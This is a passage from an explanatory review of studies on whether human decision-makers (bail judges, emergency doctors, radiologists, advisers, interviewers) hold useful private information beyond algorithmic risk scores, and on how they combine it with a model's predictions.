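This finding doesn't depend on guessing what jailed defendants would have done, so it avoids the main weakness of the study's other results. The researchers add that the misconduct rate did not fall noticeably after these events, as it should have if judges had become better at spotting danger. This is weak evidence, because even if half of the extra people jailed would have committed misconduct, the rate among those released would have fallen by only about 2.4 points, less than the estimate's standard error of 2.5. There is better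 reason to doubt that judges had learned something useful in the fact that the effect was brief and differed by race.

Angelova and colleagues suggest that a vivid case makes judges overestimate the risk posed by the next few defendants. Fear of blame could produce the same behaviour, and may also explain Albright's results from Kentucky. A judge who has just seen a release end badly may estimate the next defendant's risk correctly but be less willing to accept it. Either way, the judges' extra overrides did not come from knowledge of the defendants.

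The reaction came mainly from the weaker judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. That fits the idea that good judges are better at ignoring irrelevant events, but the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.064).

### What the judges reported

The researchers also asked judges what they pay attention to. They reached 40 of the 62, and 28 completed the relevant questions between May 2021 and January 2022. These judges rated the importance of 19 factors from 1 to 5. The researchers then counted how many judges gave each factor more weight than the median judge did.

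The 11 stronger judges and 17 weaker judges who replied gave similar weight to the facts the score uses. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Seven of the 11 put above-median weight on mental health, for example, compared with four of the 17 weaker judges. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts. Six of the 17 put above-median weight on gender, compared with one of the 11. The gap was smaller for race, at two of the 17 and none of the 11, although the study attributes the demographic difference to race.

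With groups this small, two or three different answers would change the result. The questions were also about whether to impose money bail, not whether to trust a risk score. A judge who considers a defendant's finances may set bail he can afford, and so avoid jailing him by accident, without learning anything about whether he will return to court. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider financial resources when they set bail. This seems sensible, but the survey provides little evidence that it would help judges predict misconduct.

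### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, September 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about judges and scores. It analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying a deposit. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the score and recommendation. The analysis includes only first-arrest cases, 1,891 in total, to keep one decision from influencing another.

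The study counts two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then commits misconduct, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. When the two count equally, judges made mistakes about as often with the recommendation as without it. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have behaved well. The earlier version of the article, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports that the score's disadvantage was statistically significant for missed court dates and new violent crime.

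No court in the trial set bail by the score alone, but the researchers could still narrow down how well that would have worked. Judges decided 943 cases without seeing the score, and in 284 of them the decision differed from the score's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the defendant's behaviour on a signature bond is on record. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on one.

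Suppose that 20 percent of the 195 committed misconduct, a rate invented for illustration. The judge was then wrong about 39 people and the score about 156, so the score made 117 more mistakes. Now assume that all 89 of the others would have behaved well, which is the assumption most favourable to the score. That reduces the gap by 89, but the score still made 28 more mistakes than the judge. The researchers use a more elaborate method that combines information from both halves of the trial, but it rests on the same idea.

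### Why the two studies differ

Angelova and colleagues compare judges with the score at the same release rate, but the Wisconsin study does not. When Wisconsin judges did not see the score's recommendations, they imposed cash bail in 25 percent of cases, while the score recommended it in about 36 percent. The score's recommendations could therefore have been wrong more often simply because they were harsher, even if the score ranked defendants better than the judges did.

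An invented example shows how both findings could be true of the same judge and score. Of 100 defendants, 20 would commit misconduct if released. The judge imposes cash bail on 25 people, seven of whom are among the 20, so she burdens 18 people needlessly and misses 13, making 31 mistakes. The score recommends cash bail for 36 people, 11 of whom are among the 20. Following it would burden 25 people needlessly and miss nine, which is 34 mistakes, so the judge does better by the Wisconsin count.

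But suppose that nine of the 25 people with the highest scores are among the 20. If the court imposed cash bail on only those 25, it would make 27 mistakes, burdening 16 people needlessly and missing 11. The score is better than the judge at the judge's own rate of cash bail, which is the comparison Angelova and colleagues make.

The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the threshold for cash bail is a 50 percent risk of misconduct. Few defendants are that risky, so equal weighting favours leniency. If missing someone who commits misconduct is three times as bad as burdening someone needlessly, the judge's weighted mistakes in the example add up to 57 and those of the score's original recommendations to 52, so the recommendations now do better.

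The Wisconsin count would make even the mid-Atlantic judges look successful when they released people despite a recommendation of detention. Of those people, 29 percent committed misconduct, so 71 percent of the releases would count as correct. Angelova and colleagues' measure gives a less favorable result because it accounts for whether the judges could have released safer people instead.

The Wisconsin study also measures the judge's order, while the mid-Atlantic study measures whether the defendant actually got out. The two can differ, because someone given cash bail may pay it and go home, and someone given a signature bond may stay in jail because immigration authorities want him held. The courts also used different scores, so some of the disagreement between the studies may reflect how good each score was.

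The Wisconsin trial has the stronger design for learning what happens when judges see a recommendation, because it randomized whether they saw one. Neither design isolates the effect of private information. The Wisconsin judges may have known things that the score missed, or they may just have been more lenient in a county where most people would have behaved well anyway.

The effect of showing judges the score is only weak evidence on whether their overrides improve on it. Judges who saw the score agreed with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Following the score more often should have improved accuracy if their disagreements had been mostly noise, and reduced it if they had mostly reflected knowledge. But so few decisions changed that either effect would have been hard to detect. Ben-Michael and colleagues caution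 that they used interim data, and that their results illustrate a method and are not the trial's final findings.

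## Can private information be detected in people who predict worse than the model?

A person can predict worse than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. Researchers can detect such information without identifying it, by checking whether the person can tell apart cases that look identical to the model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did this with emergency doctors in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and found that the doctors had useful information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Detecting this information doesn't establish that the doctors should override the score, and attempts to use such information have so far had modest results.

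### Accuracy is not the same as information

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation. An outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X, a private fact V and chance. The model sees X and makes the best possible use of it. The expert sees both facts but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and she adds random noise to her predictions. Her average squared error is 2.67, twice the model's 1.33. Even if an analyst rescales her predictions to minimize the error, it is 1.92. Yet her predictions reflect whether V is positive, which is information the model doesn't have. Another expert who ignored V would also predict worse than the model, so an analyst can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two has private information.

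To distinguish them, he has to look at cases with the same X. Let J be the human prediction, as before. The hypothesis that the human adds nothing is

P(Y = 1 | X, J) = P(Y = 1 | X).

In words, once we know the model's inputs, learning what the person predicted doesn't change the probability of the outcome. This is called conditional independence. It holds if she has no private information, if her information is irrelevant to the outcome, or if she doesn't use it. If the data contradict it, and her decision did not itself affect the outcome, then her prediction contains information about the outcome that no model limited to those inputs could supply.

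Passing this test is easier than beating a predicted judge. The noisy judge in the earlier example could not beat one, but her predictions would still violate conditional independence.

### Swapping the predictions

Suppose two patients have identical inputs, and doctors admit one to hospital and send the other home. If the doctors have no useful private information, their choice between the two is unrelated to which one will become seriously ill. The swapped decisions should then, on average, fit the outcomes just as well. Alur and colleagues base a procedure called ExpertTest on this idea.

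1. Pair cases whose inputs are identical, or as similar as the data allow.
2. Count the errors in the real human predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate how often the shuffled predictions did as well as the real ones.

The last step produces a p-value, the chance that someone without private information would do this well by luck. If it is very small, the analyst rejects conditional independence. He doesn't need to know what the private information is or how the person reached her predictions.

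When predictions and outcomes are both yes or no, most swaps don't change the number of mistakes. A swap changes it only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. It then turns two correct decisions into two mistakes, or the reverse. The two mistakes are always one needless admission and one missed illness, so the result doesn't depend on which kind is worse, a question that complicated the comparison of the two bail studies.

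In the simulation above, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the expert's use of V in 94 percent of runs. When the researchers also matched the pairs on V, so that no private information was left to detect, the test gave a false alarm in 3 percent of runs.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard guide to this decision, adds up points for factors such as blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests, fainting and liver disease. It runs from 0 to 23, and clinical guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

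The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned within 30 days after being sent home. About 42 percent of patients had an adverse outcome. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a given score.

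| | Share of patients admitted | Share of decisions correct | Share of patients with adverse outcomes admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

By these rounded figures, admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have avoided about 190 needless admissions and sent home about 15 more patients who later had an adverse outcome. This would have been better than the doctors' decisions unless a missed case is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless admission. Some doctors may think it is, so the score is only arguably more accurate.

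The researchers then found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change the number of errors. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did not, and in two they had done the opposite. A fair coin would produce a split at least this favourable less than once in ten billion attempts. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones.

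The evidence that the doctors' decisions contained extra information is therefore very strong, but the amount was small. If coin tosses had determined which patient in each pair got which decision, there would have been about 40 more errors among these 2,000 patients. The doctors' ability to tell identical-looking patients apart improved their accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while the rule of admitting everyone above 1 was 5 points more accurate than they were. But the doctors may have known more than their decisions show, since a doctor who admits two patients may still be confident that one is much sicker.

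A small study could easily have missed this. With 100 pairs of the same patients, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In another simulation, a person who judged 60 percent of pairs correctly had about an 80 percent chance of having her private information detected in a dataset of 1,200 cases. With 200 cases, she needed to judge about 75 percent correctly for the same chance. Failing to detect private information is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and Alur and colleagues warn against treating it as a recommendation to automate.

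### Other explanations for the 42 pairs

The test shows only that the doctors used something outside the nine inputs. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. A doctor can ask whether a patient takes them. But if the answer is already in the patient's medical record, a better model could use it too, and some of the doctors' advantage would disappear. The score also converts blood tests, blood pressure and pulse into a few broad bands, so the researchers checked whether the doctors were simply using the same measurements in finer detail. When they matched patients on the original measurements, no two were exactly alike, but among the 1,000 closest pairs the split was still 36 to 6.

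The extra information may also come from differences between hospitals rather than from what doctors know about individual patients. Suppose one of the three hospitals received sicker patients and had a policy of admitting more readily. Its patients would be more likely both to be admitted and to do badly than patients with identical inputs elsewhere. The test would then find extra information even if no doctor could tell which of two of her own patients with identical inputs was more likely to do badly. Pairing patients only within the same hospital would remove this possibility.

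Admission can also affect the recorded outcome. A specialist may treat an admitted patient for bleeding that would have stopped by itself at home. That patient counts as having had an adverse outcome, so the decision to admit him looks correct. And if a patient who was sent home later goes to a hospital outside the health system, the data wrongly show that he was fine. Alur and colleagues think these problems are limited, because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decides on treatment, and because the health system is dominant in its region. About 35 of the 42 favourable pairs would have to be errors of this kind before the result lost statistical significance, according to a coin-tossing calculation.

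The equivalent problem would make the test unusable in a bail court. The test relies on pairs of defendants in which the judge released one and jailed the other, but because of selective labels, nobody knows how the jailed defendant would have behaved.

### When the decision is meant to change the outcome

University advisers meet with struggling students to change what happens to them, which makes private information even harder to detect. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest to study advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an automated system for flagging students at risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded which of 20 interventions they made, such as correcting a student's timetable or sending them to see an instructor. The researchers tested whether receiving an intervention was related to later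 grades or staying enrolled among students with similar records, and found a relationship for five interventions at the 5 percent level. They estimate that advisers "plausibly" used information an algorithm would lack to target two in three of all the interventions they made.

A recommendation can predict the outcome even when advisers have no private information. Suppose advisers recommend tutoring by tossing a coin, and tutoring helps everyone equally. Tutored students will then do better than untutored students with the same records. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish that advisers chose the right students for an intervention. An intervention will always pass their test if advisers target it expertly, but it can also pass for other reasons.

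The advisers mentioned students' money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans in their notes, so they clearly had information that was missing from the administrative data. It is less certain that this information improved their choices. The data came from a randomised trial in which the advising programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions saw significant benefits. The trial randomised access to the whole programme, not the advisers' individual choices, so it can't isolate the effect of the extra information.

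### Cases that no available model can separate

ExpertTest needs cases whose inputs closely match, and these become scarce as the number of inputs grows. The 2024 study by Alur and colleagues used 2,893 patients from the same dataset. Grouping patients with identical inputs produced 669 groups, and most groups contained only a handful of people. With hundreds of inputs, almost every patient would be unique.

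Pairing patients whose records are similar but not identical can cause a false alarm. If one patient's blood pressure is slightly lower, a doctor may admit him for that reason, and the test may wrongly indicate that she had private information when she used only the chart. If small recorded differences shift the chance of one arrangement of the decisions from 50 percent to 50.1 percent in each of 100 pairs, the false-alarm rate rises by nearly 10 percentage points in the worst case, according to the 2023 paper's formula.

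Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the requirement that cases be identical. They begin with a class of models that an organisation could realistically use, such as small decision trees. A group of cases is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model f in it,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where Cov is the covariance and α is a small number. The patients in the group may have different records, but no model in the class can make much use of the differences to predict who will do badly. An algorithm divides all the cases into groups like this. Within each group, the analyst then uses the human predictions to estimate the outcome.

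This method does at least about as well as any model in the class because, within a group, those models can barely improve on predicting the average outcome for everyone. Their average squared error there is at least Var(Y) − 2α, where Y is the outcome. Fitting a straight line to the human predictions, J, lowers the error below Var(Y) by Cov(J, Y)²/Var(J). If J lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(J, Y)². In a group where the human predictions are unrelated to the outcome, the fitted line is flat, so they don't affect the method's predictions.

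The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models diagnosed a collapse in the same 148 patients, and within this group the radiologists could tell, to some extent, who actually had one. One radiologist correctly cleared 43 percent of the patients without a collapse, while missing 16 percent of those with one.

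Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on these patients. They measure performance by correlation with the truth, which gives no credit to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The radiologists' results are less impressive when measured by the number of mistakes. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so each model made 42 mistakes by predicting a collapsed lung for everyone. The three radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 mistakes.

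A judgment can be informative and still be a poor reason for an override. The radiologist who cleared 43 percent of the patients without a collapse found no collapse in 35 of the 148 patients, but 17 of those 35 had one. When she found no collapse, the probability of one fell from 72 percent to 49 percent. That would be useful to a doctor deciding whether to order another scan, but overruling the models because of her opinion would be right only about half the time. Her information wasn't private either, since she and the models saw the same X-rays and she must have read them differently.

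The same paper includes a task in which people did see more than the model. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried to get out of an "escape room" by solving puzzles, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 coded features of the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the most accurate set of participants. Yet when the researchers divided the photographs into three subsets that small decision trees could not usefully split, people's guesses still helped to predict success within each one. The participants could see details such as expressions and posture, which may not be among the coded features. A model trained on the photographs themselves might have picked up the same clues.

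In the emergency-room data, the method produced seven groups of patients. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes, but adding those decisions improved the overall predictions only slightly. On 724 patients set aside for testing, the average squared error was 0.136 with the doctors' decisions and 0.144 without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

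The researchers also considered using doctors selectively. For each of the seven groups, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One of these leaves a single group to the doctors and automates 86 percent of decisions. It admits 97.4 percent of patients with adverse outcomes and 53.6 percent of other patients, whereas the doctors admitted 77 percent of the others. But admitting everyone with a score above 2 does almost as well without consulting a doctor. In the full sample, that rule admits 97 percent of patients with adverse outcomes and 57 percent of the others (see the table above). The policy's small advantage could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared the policies on the same 724 patients. They caution that the policy may not be safe in practice, since guidelines require a rule to catch at least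 99 percent of adverse outcomes.

### How much a person could add

A test for private information gives a yes or no, but a hospital deciding whether to consult doctors also needs to know how much they could add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a measure. Imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcome. Let R(A) be the best average result she can achieve using only the model's prediction, A, and let R(A, J) be the best she can achieve using the human judgment as well. The value that the human adds is

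R(A, J) − R(A).

In the earlier example, the best use of the noisy judge's estimates cuts the predicted judge's squared error from 1 to 2/3, so she adds 1/3 by this measure.

We can't work out this amount from how well the person predicts alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a source of information can be almost worthless by itself but valuable when combined with another. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a disease, and that doctors should treat anyone whose risk is at least 50 percent. A model's alarm and a doctor's suspicion are each ten times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it, and the two are independent among patients with the same true condition. Either one alone raises the risk to about 9 percent, which is too low for treatment. Together they raise it to just over 50 percent.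 Conversely, an excellent doctor adds little if she relies on the same evidence as the model.

Guo and colleagues estimated these values for radiologists' written reports and five models that read chest X-rays, using blood tests to define the true outcome. For all five models, the reports and the model each added information that the other lacked. The measure doesn't show whether the radiologists knew things about the patients that weren't in the images or saw things in the images that the models missed.

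They also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or computer-generated fakes. A detection model's predictions contained about 65 percent of the value of all the information the researchers considered, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15 percent. When people could revise their answers after seeing the model's predictions, their judgments contained about 30 percent, so following the model alone would have preserved more than twice as much.

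The measure therefore gives the most someone could contribute, and she may contribute less. An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how large the difference can be, although there the model had the extra information, not the person. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then let them revise their estimates after seeing a model's. Some people saw a model that used two facts the participants couldn't interpret. Others saw an equally accurate model without those facts. By the researchers' measure, the first model offered about twice as much new information, but it reduced people's errors by only 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. When the screen highlighted where the model's information was likely to be new to them, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

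Amin and colleagues offer one explanation for such losses. In their theory, the benefit of seeing a model's recommendation is the value of its new information minus the harm people do by combining it badly with their own. They focus on people who treat the recommendation as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. If the overlap is large enough, an informative recommendation can make decisions worse. For example, a judge alarmed by a man's long record may treat his high risk score as further evidence against him, although the score is high because of the same record. She may then jail him even if she knows something reassuring that the score leaves out.

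## What happens when experimenters control who knows what?

In experiments, private information can improve people's judgments, but people often waste much of its value when they combine it with a model's prediction. Experimenters can measure this because they control what each participant sees. They can give a fact to a random half of the participants, withhold it from the model, and compare the two halves to see how much the fact helped. They can then compare what people did with the information to the best anyone could have done with it. Researchers can't make either comparison from court records, because nobody knows exactly what a judge noticed.

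### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, the radiologist gave the probability that certain abnormalities were present. The radiologist always saw the X-ray, but the researchers independently varied whether she also saw the patient's clinical history and whether she saw an AI model's predictions.

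The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, used only the X-ray, and the radiologists knew this, so the history was private information in the strict sense. It could plausibly matter because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, and if there is no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

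Most of the radiologists assessed 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, in Vietnam, assessed the same 60 patients four times, at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could see how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changed with the information. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the model's predictions and then again with them.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to assess every case. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 percent. A radiologist's error is the difference between her probability and that result. If she gives a probability of 30 percent for an abnormality counted as present, her error is 70 points.

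Seeing the history reduced the average error of about 22 points by 4 percent, or a little under 1 point. This reduction was statistically significant. Professionals therefore gained slightly from facts that the model lacked.

Even this may be too generous, because the specialists on the panel had read the history too. A note that led both them and the radiologist to suspect pneumonia would make them agree more often, whether or not the note was right. The results were similar when other participants' assessments were used as the standard, but that standard also measures agreement among radiologists rather than disease.

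### Why the model's predictions did not help them

CheXpert agreed with the panel more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised the score to 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not significantly change their average error, whether or not they also had the patient's history.

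The radiologists did take the model into account, moving their probabilities about 18 percent closer to its predictions. But the gains and losses from seeing the predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and harmed those who would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong, and correct more often.

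Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not have become less accurate in any of these groups, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would explain the pattern. They describe a radiologist's final opinion as

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × log(odds from her own evidence).

In a perfect combination, b and d both equal 1, and the radiologist calculates the likelihood ratio among patients who look the same to her. The version that fits the data best has d close to 1 and b smaller than d, which means that radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight. In that version, they also treat the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake is the one in Amin and colleagues' theory.

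The two mistakes have different consequences, as an invented case shows. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 40 percent. She would order treatment if the chance were at least 50 percent. The model makes a prediction that is twice as common among patients with the abnormality as among those without it. If the prediction reflects something she missed, she should double her odds, which raises the chance to 57 percent. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight, she reaches only 49 percent and doesn't order treatment. She misses an improvement but does no worse than she would have without the model.

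Suppose instead that the model's prediction was based on the same shadow. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, the prediction is then no more common in those who have the abnormality than in those who don't, so the correct estimate is still 40 percent. If she gives the prediction full weight as new evidence, she raises her estimate to 57 percent and orders treatment that the evidence doesn't support. Counting shared evidence twice can make a decision worse, while underweighting a model loses some of its benefit. Training that only teaches radiologists to trust the model more could therefore do harm, because their underweighting partly offsets the double counting.

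Distrust of the model does not seem to be the main reason for the underweighting. Only 16 percent of the radiologists said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. In a later experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own evidence than because they underrated the AI. A decision-maker who overrates her own evidence would override the model too often even if she knew exactly how accurate it was.

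The stakes were lower than in a hospital, since no mistake could hurt a patient. But some radiologists could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the effects of the information were not significantly different for them. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results.

The model is a bigger limitation. CheXpert dates from 2019, so its lead over 78 percent of radiologists doesn't show how current models would compare. The value of the patient's history also depends on the model not having it. If a hospital's model read the doctor's notes along with the X-ray, the radiologists there would have less private information. If the model were more accurate, underweighting its predictions would do more harm.

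### Mixing two forecasts in the same proportion

The radiologists gave the model too little weight on average. People can also get the average weight right and still go wrong, by giving themselves the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. A person who does it forms her own forecast, looks at the algorithm's, and settles on

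final forecast = w × her own + (1 − w) × the algorithm's,

where w stays the same whether or not she knows something useful about the case.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 lamps. The manager knows that an outdoor festival is coming and correctly forecasts 140 umbrellas. She has no private information about lamps, but forecasts 120 when the shop will sell only 100. If she averages the two forecasts for each product, she orders 120 umbrellas, which is 20 too few, and 110 lamps, which is 10 too many. She should have used her own forecast for umbrellas and the algorithm's for lamps.

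A fixed mix is sensible for a judge who can't tell which cases she knows more about. In the earlier example of a noisy judge, the best rule moved a third of the way from the predicted judge's estimate to hers and left an average squared error of 2/3. Now suppose all her private information concerns a quarter of the defendants. Its variance is 4 for them and zero for the rest, and her noise has a variance of 2 throughout. The variance of her information still averages 1, so a third is still the best fixed weight. But if she can say which defendants they are, the court can give her departures from the predicted judge's estimate a weight of 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds, for that quarter and ignore them for everyone else. The error is then 4/3 for a quarter of defendants and zero for the others, which averages 1/3, half the error under the fixed weight.

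Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people saw an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. Participants did tend to give the algorithm a constant weight. They stayed too close to its predictions when their private information was valuable and strayed too far when that information wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

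A bail judge can't choose a midpoint between her own judgment and the algorithm's prediction, but she can make the equivalent mistake by overriding whenever her overall impression differs enough from the score, whether or not she can identify a fact that the score omits. She will then treat overrides based on private information the same as those based on a different reading of the same criminal record.

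Predicting sales in an online task is very different from making decisions in that courtroom, because nobody loses their liberty over a wrong forecast and participants have no professional habits to draw on. The experiment is better evidence that people readily make this mistake than of how much harm it does in a court or a hospital.

### Telling people what the model cannot see

A person can vary the weight sensibly only if she knows which of her facts the model already uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had to guess at their tool's inputs.

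In a third experiment, researchers discouraged averaging and steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34 percent.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect such an approach to work. It proposes that organisations ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The algorithm then uses the answer as another input. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast when people's judgments contain random error.

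Dividing up the noisy judge's errors shows why. In the version where her private information has a variance of 1 for every defendant, suppose that 1.5 of her noise variance of 2 comes from weighing the recorded facts inconsistently and only 0.5 from misjudging the private ones. If the court asks for her overall estimate of a defendant's risk, her answer includes all of this noise, and the court can do no better than the error of 2/3. If it asks only how far her private facts should move the score, it avoids the first kind of noise. It can then give her answer a weight of two thirds, and the error falls to 1/3.

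The calculation assumes that the worker can tell which facts the model has already used. If she wrongly thinks the prediction doesn't account for an old prison term, she will adjust for it herself, and it will count twice.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people saw prompts about relevant facts that the model lacked. The prompts changed how people combined these facts with the model's output, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

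If a court tells a judge that the score ignores housing, she will probably give housing more weight, which helps only if she was giving it too little. She learns from the prompt that the fact is private, but not how much weight it deserves. She can't learn that from a list of the model's inputs either, though the list can keep her from adjusting for factors the model already includes. The two research teams ran separate experiments, so the difference in their results could also come from the tasks or the participants.

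### Interviews that contain no information

Clinical notes contain what doctors expect to matter, so the radiologists received private information that someone had already selected. A person who meets a defendant or a job applicant has to decide for herself which remarks and impressions are relevant.

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for a particular semester. Before the interviewers made their predictions, the researchers gave them the student's earlier grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor available. Most interviewers also made a prediction for a second student they had not met, using only that student's earlier average and background facts such as age, major and course schedule.

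The interviewers' predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with actual grades for students they had not met, but only 0.31 for students they had interviewed. Predicting that each student would repeat their earlier average would have achieved 0.65. The interviewers knew that average and had private information as well, yet they did much worse than this simple rule. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, a tendency for uninformative details to weaken people's reliance on informative ones.

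The experiment also included interviews in which many of the answers were meaningless. One group of interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. After a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully and followed a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes; otherwise it was no. Any interviewee following the rule would answer yes to "Do you like maths?" and no to "Do you study at weekends?"

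Interviewers rated whether the interview had given them valuable information for predicting grades. Those who had received random answers gave an average rating of 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for those who had asked the same kind of question and received honest answers, and 3.12 for those who could ask anything they liked. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that interviewers who received random answers noticed they were learning less. Their predictions were also no less accurate.

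In a second experiment, people who only watched a random interview still tended to find meaning in it. In a third, participants considered interviews so helpful that they preferred a random one to none.

The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that people can't tell a good interview from a bad one. The first experiment had many interviewers but only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two semesters, so all the correlations depend on seven grades. If one or two of these students happened to seem more or less diligent than they were, interviews in general would look misleading. In the second experiment, which used eight other grades, access to an interview made almost no difference to accuracy. One reason may be that students' earlier grades predicted their later ones less well, so an interview had less useful information to dilute. By the published figures,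 the correlation was about 0.37, compared with 0.62 in the first experiment. With the two experiments combined, the harm was still statistically significant.

Dana and colleagues also acknowledge that interviews might be defensible if an employer cares mainly about avoiding a few disastrous appointments, because exposing one could be worth a small loss of accuracy on everyone else. This is the broken-leg argument again, and an experiment that measures average accuracy in predicting grades can't refute it. But it requires interviewers to recognise disastrous candidates without raising many false alarms, and people who feel well informed by random answers may not be good at that.

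When a judge overrides a risk score after talking to a defendant, her sense that she learned something is poor evidence that she did, because the interviewers who got random answers had the same sense.

### Learning what a fact is worth

People might weigh their information better if they found out how their predictions turned out. Lin and colleagues tested this in the same set of experiments as their comparison of short and long descriptions of offenders, discussed earlier. Each of the 645 participants estimated the chance that each of 50 people would reoffend. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, whether they had been right after every case.

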